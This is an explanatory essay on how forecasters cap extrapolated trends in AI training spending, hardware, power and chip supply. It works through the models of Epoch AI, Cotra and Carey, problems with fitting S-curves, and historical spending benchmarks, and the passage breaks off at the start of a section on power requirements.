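# Physical and economic ceilings on extrapolated AI trends: how forecasters set them and how much they matter

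## Why forecasts of AI inputs need a ceiling

A ceiling, or cap, is an upper limit that a forecaster places on a quantity when extending its past trend. The quantity is usually an input to AI development, such as the money that developers spend on computing or the amount of calculation that a dollar buys. Several of these inputs have grown exponentially for a decade or more, and many forecasts of advanced AI assume that the growth will continue for a while. If extended far enough, however, these trends exceed the size of the world economy, the supply of electricity or the limits of physics. Forecasters therefore have to decide where growth stops, and past growth is a poor guide to that decision.

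### How a compute-based forecast works

A training run is the single large computation that produces an AI model. Its size is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Larger runs have fairly regularly produced more capable models, so a compute-based forecast estimates when a run of a given size will become affordable. The usual target is transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" developed this approach in detail. In 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released a simpler forecasting model with much the same structure.

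For each future year, the Epoch model starts with the amount a developer spends on the largest training run. It multiplies this by hardware price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, to get the run's physical FLOP. For instance, roughly $60 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar comes to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs in 2023. Algorithms also improve, so the same performance takes fewer operations each year. The model therefore multiplies physical FLOP by a factor for algorithmic improvement since a base year to get effective compute.

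The last step compares effective compute with a compute requirement, the effective compute that the forecast assumes is necessary for the capability in question. Write A for the algorithmic factor, I for spending, F for price-performance and T for the requirement. Transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year in which

A × I × F > T.

T is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, the central estimates range from about 10²⁸ FLOP, if training resembles one human growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it resembles all of evolution since the first neurons. These estimates differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. But T stays fixed while the left-hand side grows, and ceilings apply to the left-hand side.

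In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put hardware gains at 1.5 times a year, investment growth at 2.5 times and algorithmic gains at 3 times. These factors multiply to give growth of about tenfold a year, which would be a factor of ten billion over ten years.

### Where plain extrapolation leads

Spending shows the trouble most easily. The technical appendix to Epoch's model starts with $60 million in 2022 and, in the central case, lets the figure grow by 62.7% a year. Gross world product, the yearly economic output of all countries together, enters at $117 trillion, which is 1.95 million times larger. If world output stays flat, spending on a single training run catches up with it after

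ln(1,950,000) / ln(1.627) ≈ 30 years,

or around 2052. Letting the economy grow by 2.6% a year, the model's central value, buys less than two extra years.

Growth of 62.7% a year now looks slow. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, from the same starting point, the crossing comes after about 17 and 12 years respectively.

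Epoch's model includes a limit on spending because nobody expects one training run to cost as much as everything the world produces in a year. If the limit is 1% of gross world product, or $1.17 trillion, the trend reaches it after about 20 years at 62.7% growth a year. From then on the ceiling is binding, meaning that it changes the forecast. Until then, a forecaster with a single trend line would get the same answer without the ceiling.

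With a range of trend lines the ceiling matters sooner. In a Monte Carlo simulation the forecaster runs the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from their distributions, and counts the outcomes. The appendix to Epoch's model draws the growth rate of spending from a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. This is what twenty years of compounding does to that spread, with no ceiling and with world output flat at $117 trillion:

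| Position among the draws | Yearly growth | Cost of the largest run in 2042 | Year in which it passes gross world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 34% | $21 billion | 2071 |
| Median | 63% | $1.0 trillion | 2052 |
| 90th percentile | 91% | $26 trillion | 2044 |
| 97.5th percentile | 106% | $118 trillion | 2042 |

The median training cost drawn for 2042 is high but conceivable. In one draw in forty, however, a training run costs more than the world produces in a year, and a few extreme draws raise the mean to about $16 trillion, roughly sixteen times the median. Because these extreme draws have enormous effective compute, the simulation counts them as worlds in which transformative AI arrived early, which fills the early end of the forecast with worlds that could not exist. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that under exponential growth "uncertainty margins rapidly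 explode".

The upper tail of a forecast needs a ceiling even where the middle of the distribution looks sensible. A forecaster can truncate the distribution, which means removing the part above the ceiling and rescaling the rest to sum to one, or clip it, which means setting every value above the ceiling equal to the ceiling. Another option is a soft ceiling, which slows growth gradually as the trend approaches it.

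### Why past growth does not reveal the ceiling

It would be convenient to read the ceiling off the data. Growth in a finite system often follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens, and Cotra's model, as *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it, uses such curves for all three factors. Standard software will fit an S-curve to almost any growing series and return the level at which it flattens. The commonest kind, the logistic curve, obeys

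y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L),

where y is the current level, y′ the speed at which it rises, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. L appears only inside the bracket. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the curve is almost exactly an exponential, whatever L may be.

Suppose spending would grow by 62.7% a year without a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times today's spending, the bracket equals 0.99 and spending grows by 61.9% a year; if it is 10,000 times, spending grows by 62.7%. A forecaster would have to measure the growth rate to within a fraction of a percentage point to tell these ceilings apart, but Epoch's 80% interval for that rate ran from 34% to 91%.

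Even perfect early data may not reveal where a trend will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed S-curves whose growth starts to slow only at half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide exactly until they start to slow, so infinitely many noise-free measurements taken before then would not distinguish them. A forecaster can avoid this problem by assuming that the true curve is logistic, but the ceiling then comes from the assumption, and the resulting certainty is spurious.

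Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to test how much of an S-curve one needs to see to estimate its ceiling. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence level as 95%.) This is fairly reassuring when growth is known to have reached the halfway point, but a forecaster of AI spending does not know whether it has covered half the range or a thousandth of it.

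Fits to earlier data do much worse. For logistic growth, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop in the early to middle part of the curve. Epidemics also begin exponentially, and forecasts of them can be just as uncertain. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. Their 95% interval ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially, and they put the chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at 26%. The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so this does not show that the 26% was wrong. The wide spread of possible outcomes persisted when they used synthetic data with no errors in it, which seems to me more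 damaging for curve-fitting than the Spanish result.

Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Modis, who had by then made more than 15,000 such fits, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates tend towards twice the current level, and they suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the start. Spending that grows by 62.7% a year doubles in 17 months, so a forecaster who refitted the curve every year could go on predicting for decades that growth was about to stop.

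A recent example from AI concerns capabilities rather than inputs. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, at which an AI model fails half the time, and it fits an exponential trend to the results. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the past data, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve because METR fitted its trend to logarithms. They did not claim to prove a plateau, and wrote that the data alone could not rule out either possibility. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such fits are best avoided because, with only the left side of the curve available, small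 differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released did not follow the fitted plateau.

### Where a ceiling can come from

As a remedy, Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the process behind the series. For example, we know without any case counts that an outbreak cannot infect more people than there are. For AI inputs, the evidence from outside the series concerns how much people will pay, how much industry can supply by a given date, and what physics allows.

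Willingness to spend is the most that any developer would pay for the computing in one training run. It limits I in the inequality above. Forecasters usually express it as a share of economic output and estimate it by looking at very large past projects, which requires a lot of judgment. Epoch's 80% interval for this limit runs from 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion.

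A supply ceiling limits spending and price-performance together, since it restricts the number of chips that a developer can obtain and power at any price. The ceiling depends on the date because capacity takes time to build. During the lead time, between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it, extra money achieves little. Epoch AI puts the lead time of a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years. Its dashboard also shows the compute of frontier training runs growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If both rates held and runs did not get longer, the largest run's share of new chips would double every year, which cannot go on for long. Still, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting a fundamental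 bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy.

Physical ceilings mainly affect F. The best known is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information. Such a limit holds at any budget or date for the kind of computing it describes, but it does not determine when engineers will get close to it.

The ceiling on algorithmic progress (A) is harder to set, because neither budgets nor factories obviously limit it. Epoch AI polled its own staff to set one, and the median of the resulting distribution is a total improvement of about five orders of magnitude.

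## Setting a ceiling on training spending

To estimate willingness to spend, a forecaster has to choose whose money to count, which past project or investment boom to use as a comparison, and which measure of AI spending the resulting share of output applies to. Each choice can change the ceiling several-fold, and using the wrong spending measure can change it by a factor of several hundred.

### Carey's calculation

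In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) worked out how long anyone could afford to sustain this growth. The calculation requires a current cost, a growth rate and a spending limit.

Carey based the current cost on AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, and roughly estimated it at $10 million. The final training run would have cost $35 million at the price Google charged the public for its chips, but Carey guessed that Google's own cost was about a tenth of that, then added an allowance for preliminary experiments.

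Compute for the largest experiment was doubling every 3.5 months, which is a tenfold increase every 0.97 years. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether one used the long-run trend or the more recent one. Carey therefore concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

The limit depends on who pays. Carey took the US government to be the richest candidate. By his figures it had once spent 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of one country, on the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, and about 0.5% on the space agency NASA during the Apollo moon programme. One per cent of US GDP was then about $200 billion. That is 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, so the trend could last for

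4.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.9 years, or 4.3 × 1.39 ≈ 6.0 years.

For private companies, Carey used the research and development budgets of Amazon and Google, which were each around $20 billion a year. The same arithmetic gives 3.7 to 4.6 years, which Carey rounded to 3.5 to 4.5.

The formula for cost growth mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase in computation, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this small error gives a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 to 1.28 years and brings the government limit forward to between 4.5 and 5.5 years.

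Errors of this size hardly matter when costs grow so quickly. A ceiling ten times higher would have extended the trend by little more than a year. Carey's most generous case, in which specialised hardware makes computing a thousand times cheaper, adds three or four years, for an outer limit of about ten years. Carey called all these figures upper bounds, since the trend could stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than its funders hoped.

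### Two later versions

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated when the cost of one model would pass that of various large projects, rather than committing to a single ceiling. They extended the OpenAI trend, with a doubling time of 3.4 months, and priced the computation at Google's cloud rates. On these assumptions, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost about $450 million. The projected cost would have passed that of the National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022, the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, and a year of the Apollo programme ($450 billion) in October 2024. It would have passed US GDP in June 2026.

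The Apollo figure is about 130 times the cost of the fusion laboratory, but using one instead of the other as the ceiling moves the end of the trend by only two years. Falling computing prices also make little difference. Lohn and Musser first held the price of computing constant. When they let computation per dollar double every four years, the date when training costs would exceed US GDP came five months later. Doubling every two years delayed it until May 2027.

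This insensitivity comes from the steepness of the trend. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) repeated Carey's calculation with a slower trend, in which computation doubled every six months, and found that it could continue for roughly 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on how quickly hardware improved. These numbers can be reproduced from Carey's endpoints of $10 million and $200 billion. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold every 12 years, costs rise by about 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, and the 4.3 orders of magnitude between the endpoints take 8.3 years. Epoch AI gave the three cases weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, and used the resulting distribution to decide when growth in training computation would slow towards its older pace of doubling every 20 months or so. The date of the slowdown seems to depend on the ceiling of 1% of GDP, although that figure does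 not appear in the final projection.

### Cotra's ceiling and Epoch AI's range

Ajeya Cotra also settled on 1% in her 2020 report on biological anchors. In passages quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she caps the computing cost of a single training run at that share of the largest country's GDP, which she assumes grows by 3% a year. Her reference points were again the Manhattan Project, which she put at 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, and Apollo, which she put at 3.6% spread over its four peak years.

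There is a case for dividing several years of cost by a single year of GDP here. A project to train a transformative model might also last several years, so its whole cost could be compared with the whole cost of Apollo. Cotra guessed that such a project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final training run. Applying this ratio to her two reference points gives 0.17% to 1.8% of GDP for the final run. One per cent is towards the top of that range.

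Cotra also estimated the ceiling from company finances. Around the end of 2019, Microsoft and Google's parent company each held more than $100 billion in cash, and large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She thought such a company could borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion, or 10% to 50% of its market value, for a single risky project. She therefore expected that by 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project, with about $100 billion going to the final run. Carey's figure of $200 billion, which is 1% of US GDP, would reach about $380 billion in 2040 if it grew by 3% a year. The two estimates are within a factor of four of each other, which is fairly close for estimates of this kind.

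Cotra assumed that a training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, and she chose a doubling time of about two years to connect that figure to the $100 billion ceiling. Her estimate of what companies could eventually afford therefore sets the growth rate for the whole path, and an error in it affects every year in between. Hadshar compared this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which many forecasters instead applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Their median forecasts implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years over the longer run in Cotra's model. Of the inputs that Hadshar could compare, spending growth contributed most to the difference between the resulting timelines. One team in the tournament cited Carey's calculation as a reason to expect low spending.

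A commenter on Cotra's draft pointed out that multinational companies raise and spend money all over the world, and suggested that a ceiling based on world output might be about four times higher than one based on national output. With spending doubling every two years, it would take four more years to reach the higher ceiling. Cotra replied that she had considered world output, but would have wanted to use a smaller share of it because people coordinate less well across the world than within something the size of a nation. National GDP also offered more reference points. She was unsure about this, and thought a more detailed estimate could use the profit that a transformative model would bring its developer to calculate how much a rational company would invest. She suspected that real companies would spend less because they might not be able to raise the capital.

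Epoch AI's 2023 model set the ceiling as a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% that it described as tentative. The median is about 0.14%, or $165 billion. If US GDP is $30.5 trillion, its approximate level in 2025, that median equals 0.54% of US GDP, and the interval runs from 0.05% to 5.6%. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP comes to $305 billion, which is at about the 63rd percentile of Epoch AI's distribution. The two central estimates are therefore closer than the original percentages suggest, and the main difference is that Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty of a factor of a hundred.

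### What the Manhattan and Apollo projects cost in a year

Carey's figure of 1% of GDP for the Manhattan Project comes from a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. They divided the project's three-year cost, $2 billion, by GDP for 1945 alone. Carey's footnote wrongly describes the result as peak spending.

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive years. It also gives their shares of federal spending, 1% for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo. A claim that the Manhattan Project took "1%" may therefore refer to a three-year total or a share of the federal budget rather than a yearly share of GDP.

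Lohn and Musser took the 2.2% for Apollo from this analysis but treated it as a share of GDP, and so got $450 billion a year. The correct share gives about $80 billion. At their growth rate, training spending would reach this lower ceiling only eight months sooner, in early 2024 instead of October 2024.

Apollo's share of GDP also depends on what is counted. In 1966 NASA received $4.5 billion, or 0.55% of the $815 billion GDP, and $3.0 billion of that, or 0.37% of GDP, went to Apollo. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put NASA's peak higher, at 0.8%. Cotra's 3.6% over four years averages 0.9% a year, which is hard to reconcile with any of these figures for Apollo alone.

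Even 0.4% was spent only at the peak. Lawfare presents it as the annual share for both programmes, but Apollo averaged $1.4 billion a year over its 14 years, less than half of what it received in 1966. A forecaster who wants a yearly limit on a crash programme should probably start from 0.4% of US GDP, which Berg and Ho convert to $122 billion today.

### Are these fair comparisons?

The funders of a successful project may have been willing to pay more than it cost. The Manhattan Project's final bill was $2.2 billion, fifteen times the first estimate of about $148 million. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while remaining "completely in the dark" about the project's purpose. The project ended because the bombs worked and the war was over, and nothing suggests that the government had reached its spending limit. On this view, 0.4%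 is a lower bound on what a government would pay for a weapon it thought decisive.

Forecasters have based ceilings on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, two of the most lavishly funded technology projects in history. The Congressional Research Service compared both with US research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s. President Carter described the energy crisis as the greatest challenge the country would face apart from preventing war, yet spending on this research peaked at 0.1% of GDP. A forecaster in 1977 who used the Manhattan Project as a guide would have predicted a peak four times too high. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bomb and the moon landing each had one clear goal and one customer, the government, whereas new energy technology had to succeed in a market, as most AI models do.

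Total federal research spending is another benchmark for Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* quotes the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, who put all federal research and development at nearly 2% of GDP at its peak in 1964. A training run at Cotra's ceiling would take about half the share of GDP that the US government then spent on all research, including Apollo. That is conceivable if the government believed national survival depended on it, but it seems high for a central estimate.

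Private investment booms have been much larger. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts US railway building at 6.0% of GDP at its peak around 1870, and the telecommunications boom of 2000 at 1.2%. These figures come from an investor's blog, which also gives 0.9% for the Manhattan Project, so they deserve some caution. The railways are a good comparison for AI investment as a whole, because competing companies raised private money to build durable assets that customers would pay to use, and did not depend on government demand. But the 6.0% covered many separate lines, so it is a poor comparison for a single training run.

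Wartime spending is an even less useful guide. Tunguz puts US spending at 12.3% of GDP for the First World War and 37.8% for the Second, but those totals include soldiers' pay, ships, fuel and food, and governments raised the money with powers that no AI company has. The totals show roughly how much output a rich state can divert to all its urgent purposes together. The Manhattan Project, a single technical project, had a peak share of GDP about a hundredth as large as the total for the Second World War.

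### Matching the ceiling to the right cost

The historical shares measure a year's spending on buildings, equipment and wages, while the "cost of a training run" usually means something narrower. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, for example, counts only the computing used in the final run, not salaries or the smaller experiments that precede it. It also warns that a company's internal price for computing can differ greatly from the price it charges customers.

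The largest discrepancy comes from whether a developer counts the purchase price of the whole cluster or only its amortized cost, which is the share of the price that matches the share of the hardware's working life used by the run. Berg and Ho's calculation shows how large the difference can be. They imagine a US national project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA at its peak. The project sets aside a fifth for other costs, spends the rest on chips, and uses all of them for a single 100-day run. If chips improve by 30% a year and run at 40% of their rated speed, the run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 300 times as much as the largest run at the time, xAI's Grok 3, which used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

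The project spends $732 billion in total, but the chips still work when the run is over. If they last four years, a 100-day run uses about 7% of their life, so its amortized cost is $50 billion. A forecaster could say the same run costs 2.4% of a year's GDP, based on total spending, or 0.16%, based on amortized cost.

Epoch AI's 2023 model counts the FLOP that a chip delivers over its whole lifetime for each dollar of its price, so its spending limit applies to amortized cost. This makes the limit looser than it appears. To spend the median of $165 billion on a 100-day run, a developer would need about $2.4 trillion of hardware. Spending the upper end of the interval, $1.7 trillion, would require $25 trillion of hardware. The developer need not pay for all of it, because others can rent the machines after the run, but someone has to finance them. A longer run would need less hardware, though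 some forecasters in the 2022 tournament noted a general view that runs of more than a few months are unwise. Without much longer runs or a much larger economy, the upper half of Epoch AI's range seems too high to constrain the forecast.

How much such a mistake matters depends on growth. If a forecaster sets the ceiling too high by some factor, and the cost of the largest run multiplies by g each year, the date at which the ceiling binds moves by

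ln(factor) / ln(g) years.

The table applies this to the mistakes above, using yearly growth of 3.5-fold from Epoch AI's current dashboard and 62.7% from its 2023 model.

| Mistake | Example | Factor | Delay at 3.5-fold growth | Delay at 62.7% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several years of cost over one year of GDP | Manhattan Project: 1% instead of 0.4% | 2.5 | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |
| World output instead of US output | 1% of $117 trillion instead of $30.5 trillion | 3.8 | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |
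| Share of federal spending read as share of GDP | Apollo: 2.2% instead of 0.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| Purchase price instead of amortized cost | 100-day run on chips that last four years | 15 | 2.1 years | 5.5 years |

The mistakes multiply when they go in the same direction. Someone who remembers the Manhattan Project's share as 1% and applies it to world output gets $1.17 trillion instead of $122 billion, almost ten times as much. In Carey's day this would have shifted the forecast date by about a year, but at 62.7% growth it shifts the date by nearly five.

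### Where spending stood in 2026

Developers rarely publish what their largest runs cost, so the 2026 figure has to be estimated. Epoch AI put the most expensive run of 2023 at $61 million. If costs have since grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, the most expensive run of 2026 would cost between $0.8 billion and $2.6 billion. Starting from Grok 3 gives a similar answer. Its amortized cost was about $450 million, using Berg and Ho's figures for hardware prices, utilization and overheads and assuming that chips last four years. Another year of growth at the same rates brings that to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion. A central figure of $1.5 billion seems reasonable, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

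Total investment is much better documented. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditures in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The four companies' total is an imperfect measure of AI investment, since it includes some other spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out every other company. All US business investment in buildings, machinery and software is $4.3 trillion a year, according to *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026). The four companies' total equals 17% of that, although they spend part of it abroad.

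At the midpoint of $730 billion, the four companies are spending about 0.6% of gross world product, or 2.4% of US GDP, which is twice the share Tunguz gives for the telecommunications boom and less than half the share for the railways. Each company is also spending more than $122 billion, the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. Meta, the smallest spender, expects to spend at least $135 billion, and Amazon $220 billion.

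The next table compares both figures with the ceilings. The last column shows how long the cost of the most expensive training run would take to reach each ceiling, starting from $1.5 billion and growing 3.5-fold a year (the shorter time) or 2.4-fold a year (the longer time). It assumes the ceilings stay fixed.

| Ceiling | Amount | Four companies' 2026 investment as a multiple of it | Years until one run reaches it |
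|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0137% of world output | $16 billion | 46 | 1.9–2.7 |
| A large technology company's research budget in 2018 | $20 billion | 37 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Cotra's estimate from company finances, for 2040 | $100 billion | 7 | 3.4–4.8 |
| 0.4% of US output | $122 billion | 6 | 3.5–5.0 |
| 0.14% of world output | $165 billion | 4 | 3.8–5.4 |
| 1% of US output | $305 billion | 2.4 | 4.2–6.1 |
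| 1.46% of world output | $1.7 trillion | 0.4 | 5.6–8.0 |

Total investment has already passed every ceiling in the table except the highest, but the most expensive training run still costs less than a tenth of the lowest ceiling. A forecaster who compared total investment with a ceiling meant for a single run would conclude that growth had to stop now, and would be wrong by a factor of about 500.

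Companies' investment budgets may limit training runs before any higher ceiling does. Suppose a company buys $200 billion of computing equipment every year, roughly Google's current total capital spending, and the equipment lasts four years. Once the fleet reaches a steady size, $200 billion of equipment wears out each year, so using the entire fleet for 100 days costs $55 billion. On current trends, the most expensive run would cost that much in about three to four years. To spend more on a run, the company would have to invest more, share hardware with its rivals or train for longer.

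Analysts expect investment to grow far more slowly than training costs. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers the companies with the largest data center fleets, rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. This may well be too low, since the four companies' own plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion by July. But if the forecast is roughly right and training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 would cost about $225 billion. That is two-thirds of the cost of using all of these companies' equipment for 100 days, assuming they buy $1.2 trillion of it a year. If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year instead, the run would cost $50 billion, or about 15% of the 100-day cost, which is still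 a large share for one model but more plausible.

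## Estimating how much power and how many chips can be supplied by a given year

The supply of chips and electricity limits the size of a training run, even for a developer with an unlimited budget. Forecasters usually calculate the largest run that supply would allow in a given year by multiplying physical quantities that they can estimate separately.

### From watts and chips to FLOP

For power, the calculation is

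FLOP = watts × seconds × FLOP per joule × utilization.

A watt is one joule per second, so the first two terms give the energy the run consumes. FLOP per joule describes the hardware at its rated speed. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves, usually 30% to 40%.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained over 72 days in 2024. The cluster had 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the servers, networking and cooling around it bring the total to about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which works out at 5.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. With 40% utilization, the run comes to

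27 million × 6.2 million × 5.9 × 10¹¹ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which agrees with the usual estimate for this model.

For chips, the calculation is

FLOP = chips made × share that one developer gets × speed × duration,

where speed means what each chip achieves in practice. Suppose manufacturers have made 80 million H100s and one developer uses 20% of them for six months. If each chip achieves 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which is realistic when the calculations use 8-bit numbers, the run comes to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer needs both the chips and the power to run them, so the lower of the two results is the ceiling.

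### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) is the most thorough estimate of this kind. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and six more years at that rate would take the largest training run from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI examined whether this growth would be prevented by shortages of power, chips or training data, or by delays in communication between chips. The table gives its 80% intervals for 2030, with chips expressed as the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

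| Constraint | Supply available to one run | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Nine months of training at most | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

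The power estimate starts from the total capacity of US data centers, which was about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year, in line with utilities' plans, would bring this to 90 GW by 2030. Data centers for purposes other than AI would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to training, so one run could use 26% of the AI capacity, or 8 GW.

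Because AI gets whatever capacity other uses leave over, small changes in the growth rate of total capacity have a large effect on how much is left for AI. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only 12 GW would remain for AI, and at 20% a year, 61 GW would. This sensitivity explains much of why the range from 2 to 45 GW is so wide.

A run of 8 GW would probably have to be spread over several sites, which would need to exchange updates throughout training. The distance between sites is a fairly small obstacle. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical network of data centers across the United States, connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, in which each exchange takes 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million exchanges, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The connections would also need far more bandwidth than a single network switch can provide, but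 Epoch AI expected this to cost little compared with the chips.

The main bottlenecks in chip production in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processors. Epoch AI expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with memory and packaging capacity. Silicon wafers seemed plentiful, since Nvidia's H100s were on course to use only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, their Taiwanese manufacturer. In the median projection, one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

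Training data has the widest range because its effect on FLOP is squared. By a common rule of thumb, a developer should use about 20 tokens of data, or fragments of text, for each parameter, which is an adjustable number in the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For D tokens, the run therefore comes to

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP.

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI added images and video, but nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to, and its estimates ranged from 2 to 290. The resulting 50-fold uncertainty about the amount of data means a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the size of the run. Epoch AI left out AI-generated data, which could raise this ceiling further. It guessed that producing such data would roughly double the compute needed.

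Communication delays matter because training must finish one batch of data before starting the next, and the model's layers must run one after another within each batch. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a model with 700 trillion parameters goes through about 230 million batches in nine months, leaving a tenth of a second for each. A larger model would need more batches and more time for each, so it could not finish in nine months. The 700-trillion-parameter run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than power or chips would allow by 2030.

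Epoch AI concluded that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure is a projection of the trend in training compute, not the most that supply would allow. The median ceiling from chips alone was more than four times higher.

Forecasters who combine such estimates also have to decide how correlated they are. The lower of two uncertain quantities tends to fall below the median of either, but less so when the two rise and fall together. Epoch AI's simulation gave growth in power and growth in chip production a correlation of 0.5, since a boom would probably pay for both. Assuming independence would have lowered the combined ceiling.

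### How much power the largest runs would need

Epoch AI returned to power a year later with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) rearranges the power formula to apply to growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency).

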